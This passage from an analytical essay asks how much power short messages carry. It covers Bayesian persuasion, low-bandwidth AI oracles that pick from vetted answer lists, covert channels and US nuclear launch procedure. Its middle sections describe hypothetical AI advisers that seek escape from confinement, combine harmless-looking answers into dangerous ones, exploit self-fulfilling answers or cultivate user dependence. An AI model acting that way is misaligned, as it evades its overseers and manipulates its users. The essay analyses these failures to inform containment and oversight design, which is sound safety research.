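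*Do-Divergence* gets closer by comparing the outcomes someone achieves with the outcomes of the same mix of actions taken without regard to what they observed. A standard measure of the difference between the two probability distributions can't exceed the information the person's actions contain about their observations. For example, a sender who knows the password gets a chosen message through every time, while a sender who attaches random passwords to the same message gets it through once in 2^50 attempts. Knowing the password makes success 2^50 times likelier, a difference of 50 bits.

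The measure leaves out the other million bits because the blind sender wrote the same message. Anyone who uses it has therefore decided in advance to credit the long message to the sender's existing abilities and to assume that the password contributed only access. That may be a reasonable convention, but it can't settle who deserves the credit.

### Whether background knowledge should count

A password works because somebody has built a lock that responds to it. In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, dr s (2023) asked what such a setup requires in a world where the laws of physics never destroy information. The model is a long tape of bits that changes step by step under a fixed, reversible rule. An actor can set the bits in one region, see those in a second and try to write a chosen pattern in a third. The tape also holds a supply of known zeros and ones, which the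 rule uses up like fuel.

dr s found no upper limit on how much control an actor can gain by observing one bit. But the world must already contain a mechanism, or "lock", that provides this control, and the actor must know the rules. The simplest lock compares two bits and, if they match, swaps two others. It takes three basic steps, each of which names three positions on the tape. If the tape has 1,024 positions, naming each one takes ten bits, so a full description of the lock takes 90 bits and gives control over just one bit. Steps that the actor doesn't know about also gradually scramble the bits the plan relies on.

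A commenter thought that we should count the receiver's background knowledge as well as the message. Suppose a thief steals the 40-bit login of the richest player in an online game and gains the equivalent of 1,000 bits of control. A thief who knew nothing about the game could do very little with the account, so the commenter concluded that we should add what the thief already knew to the 40 bits before comparing the total with the control gained.

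dr s agreed up to a point, since rules written out in full always take more bits than the control they provide. But rules can be regular, and then a short description covers them. Take a tape with 2^30 positions, about a billion, and a lock that swaps about a million bits when two others match. In a version of the model whose basic steps name four positions, each swapped bit needs 120 bits of description, or about 126 million bits altogether. An instruction to repeat the same step a million times needs only about 140. The actor then gains control of a million bits from 140 bits of rules and one observation. The thief is in a similar position, since stealing an account doesn't require reading the game's source code. For this reason dr s doubted that the commenter's claim could be a strict theorem.

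The reply correctly traces the thief's power mostly to the game and the thief's familiarity with it, but this is a much weaker reason to discount the login. The thief knew the game just as well the day before, so this knowledge can't explain why the account was emptied today. Long messages also depend on background knowledge. An official who receives the full text of an emergency plan still needs to know the language, the local roads and how to run an evacuation. If relying on prior knowledge meant that a ten-bit message couldn't have large effects, the same would be true of the 200-page version.

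### Two causes and four cases

The eight-plan example from the theorems makes the dispute easier to test. One plan is worth 800 and the others are worth nothing. An office may have the list, a message naming the right plan, both, or neither.

| | No message | Message |
|---|---|---|
| **No list** | 0 | 0 |
| **List** | 100 | 800 |

The 100 is the average from picking at random. An office with only the message has the number "7" and nothing to look up.

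If the list comes first, it adds 100 and the message then adds 700. If the message comes first, it adds nothing and the list then adds 800. Dividing the credit would require a fixed amount for each that gives the right total in every case. Those amounts would have to be 100 for the list and zero for the message, but they add up to only 100 of the 800 the office actually gets, and the remaining 700 appears only when it has both.

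Averaging the two orders would credit the list with 450 and the message with 350. That might be a fair way to split a bonus between the planners and the sender, but it is one convention, and others would split the money differently.

In *Annotation*, an article about causes in genetics, Lewontin (1974) uses the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin thinks it would be absurd to compare their contributions by measuring the volume of mortar against the number of bricks. The list and the message are related like the work of the man who mixes the mortar and the man who lays the bricks.

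We can still measure how much difference each cause makes across a stated set of cases. Among offices with the list, those that get the message earn 700 more, and among offices that get the message, those with the list earn 800 more.

A measure of causation from the philosophy of biology also depends on the set of cases. *Measuring causal specificity*, by Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, uses information theory to measure how specific a cause is to its effect, and shows that the result is undefined without probabilities for the states of the cause. If the office always obeys, the message has three bits of specificity when the sender names each of the eight plans equally often, but none when the sender always names plan 7, even though the office still does everything that plan requires.

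Biologists express the sceptic's view of switches by saying that some causes merely "permit" a process, while others instruct it. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, gives the example of a protein whose presence can trigger the formation of an entire body part, but which biologists call permissive. A bare "go" would also be permissive, while a message that picks one of 1,024 plans comes closer to instructing. But a permissive cause can still be decisive, because the process may not start without it.

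Someone who wants to prevent harm doesn't need to work out how much of the effect comes from the message and how much from the list. Suppose one of the eight plans would lose 800, the others are harmless, and a malicious sender names the bad one. Blocking the message reduces the expected loss from 800 to 100, since the office might still pick that plan at random. Deleting the plan reduces the loss to zero whether or not a message arrives. Editing the list is therefore the better protection when people can recognise the bad plan in advance. This is one reason to ask who writes the options for a nuclear launch.

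### What a short answer costs to find

Deciding which plan to pick also takes work, which the sceptic leaves out by describing a sender who merely picks one. Naming the best of a million plans takes 20 bits, but if the plans follow no pattern, the sender may have to evaluate every one to be sure which is best. At an hour per plan, that would take one analyst about 114 years without a break.

Other 20-bit answers take little work to find. If the million plans are sorted by price and the ministry wants the most expensive one it can afford, the analyst can check the plan in the middle of the list, discard the half that can't contain the answer, and repeat. This takes about 20 checks.

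Bits of optimization don't distinguish between these cases. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure doesn't account for the number of trials. Someone who guesses the best plan on the first try and someone who works through the whole list both score about 20 bits. Yudkowsky told another commenter that effort was separate from what he was measuring, because a problem that is hard for one mind may be trivial for another.

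As plans gain components, the time needed to search them all grows much faster than the length of a plan's name. Six components with ten options each give a million possible plans. A seventh raises that to ten million, which adds only 3.3 bits to the plan's name but makes a full search take ten times as long. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* points out that if every extra component improved the best plan by the same amount, the benefits of searching would grow only with the logarithm of the time spent, though it questions whether the gains are that even.

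Even a one-bit answer can take a lot of computation to produce. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* discusses reinforcement learning, in which a language model attempts a task and a program checks the result. The model may have to produce thousands or even millions of tokens (fragments of text) before the check gives it a single bit to learn from. By contrast, when a model learns by predicting existing text, each token can provide up to about 16 bits.

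The effort that searching takes also limits what the receiver can check. An office told to carry out plan 614,208 can evaluate it in an hour and may find that it is good. To confirm that it is the best one, the office would have to repeat the sender's search, and if it had the resources to do that, it wouldn't have needed the message.

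## Whether a short list of answers restrains an adviser with its own aims

An office that can't repeat the sender's search has to take the recommendation on trust, which is risky if the sender's aims differ from the office's. Economists have worked out how much such a sender can gain from a rational receiver. Their results help show whether a short list of permitted answers would restrain an AI adviser.

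### A prosecutor with two messages

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A judge must convict or acquit each defendant. She regards convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty as equally bad, so she convicts when she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

If the judge hears nothing, she acquits everyone. If the prosecutor's investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30%. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that is deliberately imprecise. Out of 100 defendants, it reports "guilty" for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. It reports "innocent" for the other 40. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works. When she hears "guilty", she knows that half of the defendants in that group are guilty, which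 is just enough for her, and she convicts all 60. (The model assumes that she convicts when the two verdicts look equally good.)

The report does not make the judge right more often. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the report, she is right about 30 guilty defendants and 40 innocent ones, which is also 70. The value of information, as defined earlier, is therefore zero, although the report changes the verdict in 60 cases out of 100 and leads her to convict 30 innocent people. A message from a sender with its own aims can have large effects even when it is worth nothing to the receiver.

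The judge could protect herself by demanding stronger proof, even with the message still one bit long. If she convicted only when guilt was at least 90% likely, the prosecutor could get only about three innocent defendants convicted along with the 30 guilty ones, and the conviction rate would fall from 60% to about 33%.

The prosecutor in this model has to choose the investigation openly and report its result truthfully. If he could say "guilty" whatever he found, a judge who understood his motives would ignore him. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating would serve the sender better, so no prosecutor could get this judge to convict more than 60% of defendants.

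The proof assumes that the judge understands how the prosecutor produces his reports. If she mistook a dishonest prosecutor for an honest one, he could get 100 convictions out of 100 with the same one-word message. People who consult an AI may know much less about how it chooses its answers than the judge in the proof knows about the prosecutor.

### Why more words don't help the prosecutor

Suppose the prosecutor adds a third message, "probably guilty", and the judge convicts after hearing that too. He could merge it with "guilty" and get the same result. If convicting is her best choice after either message, it is still her best choice when she knows only that he sent one of the two. He can keep merging messages until there is one for each action, and each message then amounts to a recommendation. A sender therefore never needs more messages than the receiver has actions. With two possible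 verdicts, one bit is enough, and a longer message wouldn't let Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor raise the conviction rate above 60%.

In the model, limiting an adviser to five bits does not reduce its influence over a rational receiver with 32 plans, because five bits are enough to pick out any one of them. A limit can reduce that influence only when it permits fewer messages than there are plans. The model leaves out the arguments and instructions that can make longer messages more dangerous in practice.

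### What one more message is worth

Aybas and Turkel (2026), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, study senders who have too few messages. In one example, a loan officer investigates a borrower in detail but must report to the credit committee using the bank's fixed list of grades. They cite a 1998 survey of the 50 largest American banks, in which the number of grades ranged from two to the low twenties.

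Let V(k) be the best average payoff a sender can get with k different messages, where k is at least 2. Aybas and Turkel prove that one more message adds at most

2/(k − 1) × V(k).

A third message can therefore triple the sender's payoff, and a fourth can double the payoff from three. An eleventh adds at most 22%, and a thirty-third at most about 6.5%.

Suppose a sender has found the best way to use ten messages. Each message contributes part of the average payoff, and the two smallest contributions add up to at most 20% of the total. If the sender merges those two messages into one, the other eight still bring in at least 80% of the original payoff, even if the merged message contributes nothing. Nine messages can therefore achieve at least 80% of what ten can, so adding a tenth raises the payoff by at most a quarter.

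The argument assumes that "nothing" is the worst outcome for the sender. Aybas and Turkel set the sender's lowest payoff to zero. Without some such convention the percentages would mean little, and the same is true of the limit on ratios for honest advice. Like Kamenica and Gentzkow, they also assume that the two sides begin with the same beliefs, that the sender commits publicly to a way of choosing messages, and that the receiver draws the right conclusions.

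The formula starts at two messages because a sender with only one can't convey anything. The gain from one message to two has no percentage limit, and it takes the prosecutor from no convictions to 60%. After that, the maximum percentage each extra message can add shrinks. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to weaken an adviser by shortening its list. Cutting the list from 32 answers to 31 removes at most a sixteenth of the adviser's best payoff, and cutting it to 16 leaves at least 24% of that payoff. Cutting it to two might remove nearly all of the payoff or, as in the courtroom, none.

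The limit applies to the percentage gain from an extra message, and the absolute gain can grow. Suppose a machine has ten equally likely faults, each with its own repair. The owner pays for a repair only when at least 80% sure it is the right one, and the mechanic earns the same fee for any repair. With two messages, the mechanic can say "fault 1" or "I don't know". He says "fault 1" whenever that is the fault, and when it isn't, just often enough to leave the owner 80% sure. This gets him a repair 12.5% of the time.

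Each further message, up to the seventh, lets him do the same with another fault and adds 12.5 percentage points, which brings him to 75%. The eighth adds 25 points, because with eight faults to name he can spread the two remaining faults thinly among them and never has to say "I don't know". That gain is a third of the 75% he had before, the most the theorem allows.

Aybas and Turkel see similar behaviour in the ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold in slices. They cite Griffin and Tang's study of 916 such deals from 1997 to 2007. On average, a major rating agency gave its top grade, AAA, to 75.5% of each deal, while its own model implied 63.4%. Among the AAA slices issued before April 2007, only 1.3% met the agency's published default standard for that grade. These figures fit a sender who stretches the best category as far as buyers will accept, though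 they don't prove what the agency intended. Buyers could read the grade at a glance, but the short list of grades did not prevent the stretching.

### The case for a list of safe answers

The best argument for a low-bandwidth oracle holds even if short messages are powerful. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst about the AI. It can be arbitrarily intelligent, its highest goal is to escape confinement, and at least one of its possible outputs would eventually get it released. If it could choose freely, it would choose that output.

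Their remedy is to have people draw up a list of answers, after making sure that none of them could lead to an escape, and to let the AI only pick from that list. The AI would still prefer to send the message that frees it, but that message isn't on the list. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no", and Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that either word would get the AI released.

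If every answer on the list is safe, the AI can't choose a dangerous one. This holds however clever or hostile the AI is, so nobody has to find out what it wants. But the protection depends entirely on whether the answers are safe.

Armstrong and O'Rourke add two conditions. First, the AI should care only about the reward for its next answer, which people settle before asking anything else. An AI that cared about later rewards might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but together form a dangerous message. Second, the question should not be one where the AI can make its answer true simply by giving it.

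In their stock-picking example, the investors act on the AI's answer, wait a week and rank all the companies by performance. If there are N companies and the chosen one comes in at rank r, the reward is

(N − r)/(N − 1).

With 500 companies, the AI gets a reward of 1 for picking the best, about 0.8 for picking the hundredth best and 0 for picking the worst. The episode then ends.

The method also works for questions with no obvious measure of success. A funder deciding which research project to support could fund the one the AI names and another chosen at random, then reward the AI according to how much better its choice turned out. The funder's judgement can be entirely subjective, because the AI only has to predict what the funder will think.

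### Answers that make themselves true

The stock-picking question may break the last of these conditions. Investors who hear that the AI has picked a company may buy its shares and push up the price, which would make the answer come true because the AI gave it. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions are those that let the AI make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it. They want questions whose best answer is the same as it would have been if the AI had said nothing, a property they call *top answer preserving*.

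Some made-up numbers from one of their experiments show how much freedom a self-fulfilling question can give the AI. The experiment was about another design, which rewards the AI only when nobody sees its answer. If nobody saw a forecast, 26 companies would make profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people see a forecast for a company, it makes 70% of what it would have made plus 60% of the forecast. A company on course for a profit of 6 therefore makes 7.8 if the AI forecasts 6.

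Now suppose the AI may name one company as the most profitable and publish a forecast for it. It picks a company on course for 15 and forecasts 26.25. The company then makes 10.5 plus 15.75, which equals the forecast and exceeds the strongest company's 25. A suitable forecast can do the same for any company on course for at least 15, so the question has eleven correct answers. An AI rewarded for naming the top company could choose among them to suit its own aims and still receive the full reward.

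A small investor who keeps the answer private and whose trades don't move the price has little to fear from the answer influencing the outcome. A government choosing an emergency plan can't avoid that influence, because it asks the question in order to act on the answer. It needs a plan that will still be the best after it is announced. The fastest evacuation route, for example, might become slower than the others once everyone hears about it.

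A commenter on *Contest*, a 2019 post offering prizes for good questions to put to such an AI, raised another objection. In the commenter's scenario, people ask the AI to choose among several courses of action, one of which would stop a hostile AI that is about to appear. If the hostile AI would give the adviser the highest possible reward, the adviser will recommend a different course. Every option might be a sensible project that people would gladly carry out. The harm comes from passing over the one that would have stopped the hostile AI, so inspecting the options for hidden dangers would not reveal it.

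### Thirty-two answers

In practice nobody can be certain that every answer is safe. Suppose a list has 32 answers, so that naming one takes five bits, and each answer independently has a probability p of being harmful. A hostile AI that knows which answers are harmful will pick one if there is one. The chance that it finds at least one is

1 − (1 − p)³².

With a five-bit message, this is about three in 100,000 if p is one in a million, and about 81% if p is 5%.

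| Chance that each answer is harmful | 2 answers (1 bit) | 32 answers (5 bits) | 1,024 answers (10 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.0002% | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 2% | 28% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 10% | 81% | almost certain |

The content of the list matters more than its length. A hostile AI with ten bits and a carefully checked list has about a 0.1% chance of finding a harmful answer, compared with about 10% for one with a single bit and a careless list.

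Length still matters when p is fixed. Someone who picked an answer at random would do harm with probability p, and a hostile chooser can multiply this by at most 32. The same 2^k limit applies to honest advice, where the sender looks for the best option instead of the worst.

Multiplying by 32 gives an upper limit even if the answers aren't independent, so the reassuring figure for the carefully checked list doesn't depend on independence, but the 81% figure does. If one mistake by the reviewers would make all 32 answers harmful, and otherwise none would be, the chance of harm is only 5%.

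The main benefit of a short list is probably that people can read all of it. A reviewer who spends a day on each answer needs about a month for 32 answers and nearly three years for 1,024. Nobody could review every text that an AI might write in 600,000 bits.

It would be hard to show that p is as low as one in a million. If the reviewers relied on testing alone, they would need about three million trials without any harm to be 95% confident. They can reason about how a reader could react to the word "yes", but the danger of "carry out plan 614" is in the plan rather than the words, so they have to judge all 200 pages of it and the circumstances in which the AI might recommend it.

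Circumstances are the hardest part to check. Opening a dam's floodgates may save a town one night and drown it another. If the permitted answers are "open" and "shut", each is dangerous on some nights, and deleting either would leave the AI nothing to choose. Checking the list therefore offers no protection, even though the message is only one bit. As with the skier who obeys a wrong "rent", the damage depends on what the receiver does next. A list can be made safe only if people can remove the dangerous options and still have a choice worth asking about.

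### Adding up many answers

Even a well-checked list protects people for only one answer at a time. Two answers from a list of 32 can form 1,024 sequences, and three can form 32,768. Reviewers who approved the 32 answers separately checked none of these sequences. This is why Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against joining half-answers from two AIs when nobody can verify the first half on its own.

Limiting how much an adviser can send over a long period may not be enough to restrain it. Computer security has a similar problem with *covert channels*, which pass information through a computer system in ways its designers never intended. Analysts usually measured the danger by the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information in the long run. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, argue that capacity alone is not enough to measure the danger.

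In one example, the first bit takes one unit of time to send, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the average rate falls towards zero as the message gets longer, and the channel's capacity is zero. Yet four bits arrive without error in 15 units, so a channel with zero capacity can still leak a four-bit secret.

A channel's capacity doesn't reflect what is at stake in a message. An adviser limited to an average of one bit a month could still send the bit that opens the floodgates. Moskowitz and Kang propose using a *small message criterion* alongside capacity. The system's owners decide how many bits they could tolerate leaking, within what time and with what accuracy, and set stricter limits when the information is more sensitive.

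Limiting how often advice can trigger an action may work better than limiting its length. *Friend or Foe* (2025) analyses how to delegate decisions to an AI whose aims are unknown. Suppose 30% of patients need a treatment and the designer lets the AI choose 10% of all patients to receive it. A helpful AI picks patients who need the treatment, and a hostile one picks patients who don't. The hostile AI can't also get the other 90% treated, because the designer knows that at most a third of them need it. The limit therefore caps both the harm and the benefit at a tenth of the patients.

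This protection can fail when the treatment is needed more often. In another example from *Friend or Foe*, a hostile AI can get the designer to treat the three fifths of patients who don't need it. The designer knows too little about who needs treatment to rule out the AI's false account. Each patient's treatment is still a yes-or-no decision, so again the number of bits doesn't explain the difference.

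### Advisers that people come to rely on

Recent proposals for AI that only gives advice tend to rely on the AI's aims for safety. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", trained to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. The paper accepts that even a system that only answers questions can affect the world, and that an honest prediction can change the outcome it predicts. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) raises the same concern about predictions and cites an older argument that isolating an AI offers little safety if its aims conflict with those of its users. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a question-answering AI in a lasting relationship with the world as an agent that acts through text, with reduced "action-bandwidth", which implies that an AI with limited output is still an agent.

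Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models mathematically how such a relationship can go wrong. The model tracks the share of a user's behaviour that follows the advice. This share can grow as the adviser encourages reliance, and it shrinks when the encouragement stops. The adviser's reward is the user's approval, and users who rely more on the adviser approve of it more. In each round, the adviser can give either its most helpful answer or a slightly worse one that makes the user more dependent.

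In Oberman's numerical example, encouraging dependence immediately loses the adviser 0.1 units of approval. It also brings 1% of the user's remaining independent behaviour under the adviser's influence, which gains the adviser up to 0.01 units in every later round. The adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. If a session lasts 15 rounds, encouraging dependence in the first round gains about 0.097 units, less than the 0.1 lost. With 16 rounds it gains about 0.102, so the adviser's best strategy is to start making the user dependent.

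Checking the adviser once, before people start using it, doesn't prevent this. At that point the user hardly relies on it, so no single message can do much harm, but later messages can increase reliance beyond the level the check measured. Oberman shows that a fixed cap on reliance, enforced from outside, limits how much control the user can lose from then on. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to encourage dependence, similar to Armstrong and O'Rourke's proposal to settle the reward after each answer. Neither measure reverses what the adviser has already steered the user into doing.

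These results apply only partly to short lists. Oberman assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the user could do, which a short list allows only if the user has equally few options. The paper's smallest example is short enough, with two actions and three messages, but it also needs a message that increases dependence. An adviser that can send only plan numbers cannot flatter the user, though it might increase dependence by correctly answering a run of minor questions.

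## The evidence of nuclear launch orders

The procedure for launching American nuclear weapons is a clear real case of a short message that selects a prepared plan, and enough of it is public to follow from the first warning to the launch. It involves two kinds of short message. A senior officer recommends an option to the president, who can ignore the advice. The president's choice then goes out as an order to crews who have trained to carry it out within minutes.

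### From warning to launch

Bruce Blair was a Minuteman missile launch officer during the Cold War and later studied nuclear command at Princeton. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), he describes the procedure minute by minute, starting when a Russian missile lifts off.

Within a minute of a missile's launch, infrared satellites detect its hot exhaust and send the data to several command posts, including Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for US nuclear forces. By minute four, the warning teams must report how confident they are that nuclear missiles threaten North America. They have three possible answers ("no", "medium" and "high"), so the report contains at most about 1.6 bits. If the answer is medium or high, officers notify the president and call whichever advisers they can reach.

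Between minutes nine and ten, the head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the response options. The briefing covers the consequences of each option, mainly civilian deaths in Russia, and ends with a recommendation. The briefing may last only 30 seconds, according to *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018).

The president has until about minute 17 to decide. Meanwhile, ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the warning teams update their predictions of where the missiles will land. The president then tells the Pentagon war room, where officers have been listening to the whole conference, which option to execute. The officers ask for a code that proves the president's identity.

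By minute 20, the war room has written the launch order and sent it directly to the crews of submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. The crews check its codes. The land-based missile crews then set the targets for the chosen plan, unlock the missiles and send the launch signals by minute 22. The missiles leave their silos over the next five minutes, and the first Russian warheads explode in the United States between minutes 27 and 30. Submarines start firing at about minute 35, each launching a missile every 15 seconds. Bombers need eight to twelve hours.

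The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) and Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 report from the Federation of American Scientists, both support this outline. The *Defense Primer* estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide.

Neither account is fully independent of Blair's. The Congressional Research Service quotes him on how fast the weapons would fire, and Knight-Boyle cites his timeline. But Knight-Boyle also interviewed Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, and Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon official who worked on nuclear plans, and both confirmed the main steps.

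The accounts disagree about who advises the president. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, says the duty officer in the Pentagon war room briefs the president and makes the recommendation. This officer is a one-star general or admiral, or a colonel standing in for one. The head of Strategic Command only adds information about the forces. In the two later accounts, as in the 2019 timeline, the head of Strategic Command explains the options. The practice may have changed, or it may depend on who answers the phone first.

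### What the order contains

The order contains the option to execute, the time of launch, codes that authenticate it and codes that unlock the weapons. Blair describes it as "1/2 length of a Tweet!", which would be 140 characters under Twitter's 2019 limit of 280. Knight-Boyle reports about 150 characters, citing a 2017 Bloomberg graphic. Blair had cited the same graphic on another point, so the two figures may have a common source.

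The number of options is secret. Suppose there are 50. Choosing one then takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits.

To compare this with the whole order, suppose also that each character can be any of 26 letters or ten digits. Each character can then hold 5.17 bits, and 150 characters can hold about 775. The choice of plan uses less than 1% of that capacity and fits into two characters. If the order gives the launch time to the minute within the next 24 hours, the 1,440 possible times require another 10.5 bits, or three characters.

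That leaves about 145 characters for authentication, unlocking and any formatting. The result hardly depends on whether there are 50 options or 1,000, because two characters are enough to identify one in either case.

A system built on short orders needs the extra characters, even though they don't help choose a plan, because a plan number doesn't show who sent it. If two characters were enough to start an attack, a forger who typed two at random would name a real plan about once in 26 attempts. With a secret ten-character code added, random typing would succeed about once in 3.7 million billion attempts.

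Even without codes, readers of a long written order could notice if it referred to the wrong units or gave a reason that made no sense, and they could usually correct a misspelt word. But a plan number with one wrong digit may be the number of another plan. Blair warns that a single wrong digit entered by a launch crew could make the difference between striking remote missiles in Siberia and destroying Moscow. Authentication wouldn't catch this mistake, because the crew types in the plan number after checking the codes.

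Authentic codes also don't prove that anyone intended an attack. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

Naming a plan normally gives the receiver no new abilities, but a launch order also contains unlock codes, without which these crews can't fire their weapons. According to Blair, the military fitted the locks to bombers in 1970, to land-based missiles in 1977 and to submarines only in 1997. Until then, submarine crews could physically launch without a code from outside.

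A launch order therefore combines a selection message of a few bits with a much longer key. Like the password that guards a million-bit channel, the key gives access to something far larger than itself. Its length is the same whether the plan calls for one warhead or hundreds.

### Who writes the options

The president starts the planning by issuing general guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails. As Knight-Boyle explains, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn this into more detailed instructions. Military planners then select targets and assign weapons to them, and lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. The finished options go into the "black book", which a military aide carries near the president in a briefcase known as the football.

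Planners keep revising the options after that. If Russia dismantled some missile silos under a treaty, planners would remove them from the plan for attacking silos and add any new ones that Russia built. The president could choose the same option in two different years and get different attacks.

The black book once held a thick set of war plans. President Carter complained that they were too complicated for a quick decision, so the military reduced them to a simpler list. A former aide to President Clinton compared the list to a "Denny's breakfast menu".

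A short description makes an option easier to choose, but the president has to trust that it matches the plan. Blair says that during the Cold War it sometimes didn't. A president who ordered a major strike that supposedly avoided Soviet cities would have discovered afterwards that it had destroyed all the major cities. Military planners had refused access to senior civilians who wanted to check that the options followed the president's guidance. A president who misunderstood an option could have sent the correct number for it and still ordered a strike he didn't intend.

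The president can also do nothing, or ask for an option that isn't on the list. Former officials told Knight-Boyle that planners could put together a strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but that a crisis would leave no time to design one with hundreds of weapons and entirely new objectives. Blair estimates that a new option would take hours to days, compared with minutes for a prepared one. The president therefore depends more on the list when time is short.

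Planners also had great influence over the only wartime use of nuclear weapons, though it followed a different procedure. In July 1945, General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, drafted a directive ordering the air force to drop the first atomic bomb on one of four cities (Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki) once the weather allowed. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved it.

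President Truman later wrote that the final decision on where and when to use the bomb was his. Knight-Boyle points out that Truman took no part in selecting the targets, and that he acknowledged that the air force commander, General Carl Spaatz, had some latitude over the city and the date. Picking one of four cities takes two bits. Those two bits determined which city the first bomb would destroy, but other people had already written the list. The case could support the view that the power lies with the list rather than the message.

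### What advisers and crews may do

Advisers can influence the decision but can't block it. In Blair's timeline, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and about ten other senior officials join the emergency conference if officers reach them in time, and they only listen unless the president asks for their views. Blair says that in some exercises and real alerts none of them joined, leaving the president alone with the head of Strategic Command. A single recommendation then carries much more weight than it would if several advisers were arguing.

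The accounts differ on the defense secretary's role. The Congressional Research Service thinks the secretary might confirm that the order came from the president, though an officer in the Pentagon could do this instead. Blair says the secretary doesn't confirm the order. The secretary has no veto in either account.

Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to discussion and changes to the order more often than to refusal. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that, as head of Strategic Command, he would have responded to a president's unexpected request for a strike by asking what was happening and whether vital national interests were at stake. This safeguard takes time, which a president has when starting the process but not when facing incoming missiles. Prepared options also have an advantage over new ones because military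 lawyers have already approved them.

In his 2025 written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, Correll said that before recommending the use of strategic forces he would consider, among other things, the president's objectives, the consequences of using the forces and of not using them, and the effects on the vital interests of the United States and its allies. A recommendation that takes only a few bits to state may therefore rest on a great deal of judgement, and the president has a few minutes at most to ask about it.

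Launch crews have far less discretion. They open a safe and compare the codes in the order with codes on a sealed card. A match shows that the sender had access to the right codes, but not that the president approved the attack. Blair points out that the Pentagon war room and the alternate command centres hold all the codes in the order. The president's own code, on a card known as the "biscuit", only proves the president's identity to the war room, and the crews never see it.

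Blair was on duty in Montana in 1973 when, around midnight, he and his crewmate received an emergency message telling them to prepare to fire. They took out their launch keys and strapped themselves into their chairs. They assumed that President Nixon was in charge, but, as Blair later learned, Nixon was asleep, and a group of senior officials had ordered the alert without him. The message was not a launch order, but the crew could not tell from it who had made the decision.

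An attack could go ahead even if some officers refused to launch. Five crews of two officers control each group of 50 land-based missiles, and Knight-Boyle reports that two crews are enough to launch them, so the missiles would still fire if the other six officers refused. Submarine crews may have more opportunity to check an order. A submarine launch reportedly needs four people, and Blair says that a submarine would surface to confirm an order that arrived without an earlier increase in alert.

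### A false alarm

The most consequential message in the timeline may be the warning teams' report, because it determines whether anyone wakes the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told Blair in 2009 that a false report had nearly led to the president being woken.

By Blair's account, Brzezinski got a call in the middle of the night in 1979 and learned that Soviet submarines had launched 220 missiles at the United States. A second call raised the number to 2,200, which meant an all-out attack. Brzezinski got ready to phone Carter, and his biggest worry was how to convince a groggy president that the attack was real and required an immediate nuclear response. Then he learned from a third call that it was a false alarm.

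Brzezinski was recalling the night 30 years later, so the details may not be exact. By his account, though, he had already accepted the warning, and the process stopped because the correction arrived before he had called the president, not because of his own judgement.

Under the official timetable, a correction can easily come too late. The warning teams have three minutes to assess an alert. Blair writes that in the two most frightening false alarms, the teams took eight minutes to cancel the warning, and their superiors fired them on the spot for the delay. To meet the deadline, they would have had to answer "no", "medium" or "high" five minutes before they worked out that nothing was coming.

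*Американский Think Tank*, a Russian-language news report from RTVI, relays the political scientist Nathan Orlando's account of the best-known Soviet case. In September 1983, a warning system indicated to Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov that five American missiles were on their way. Petrov concluded that the alarm was false, because a serious first strike would have involved far more than five. He had only two possible answers, but he chose between them by comparing the warning with what he knew about how a nuclear war would probably start. An "attack" signal without the number of missiles would have given him nothing to compare.

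### Whether the recommendation changes the choice

The public record shows that a government has built its most destructive force around short orders and prepared plans, but not how often a short recommendation changes what a president does. No president has ever chosen an option from this briefing during a real nuclear attack. According to Blair, even the worst false alarms of the Cold War never reached the president. Officers have since notified Presidents George W. Bush and Obama of ambiguous missile launches. Neither ordered a nuclear strike, but what either would have done with different advice is unknown.

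Some evidence suggests that the briefing pushes presidents towards launching. General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, said that the system was structured to drive the president towards a launch before the enemy's warheads arrived. Blair reports that people who play the president in exercises complain of being rushed into a decision. When Carter took part in an exercise, he responded to a limited Soviet strike with a massive attack, according to a general who stood beside him.

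However, Butler describes the whole procedure, so it is hard to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the deadline and the fear. The Carter story doesn't include what his advisers recommended, so he may have followed their advice or overruled it.

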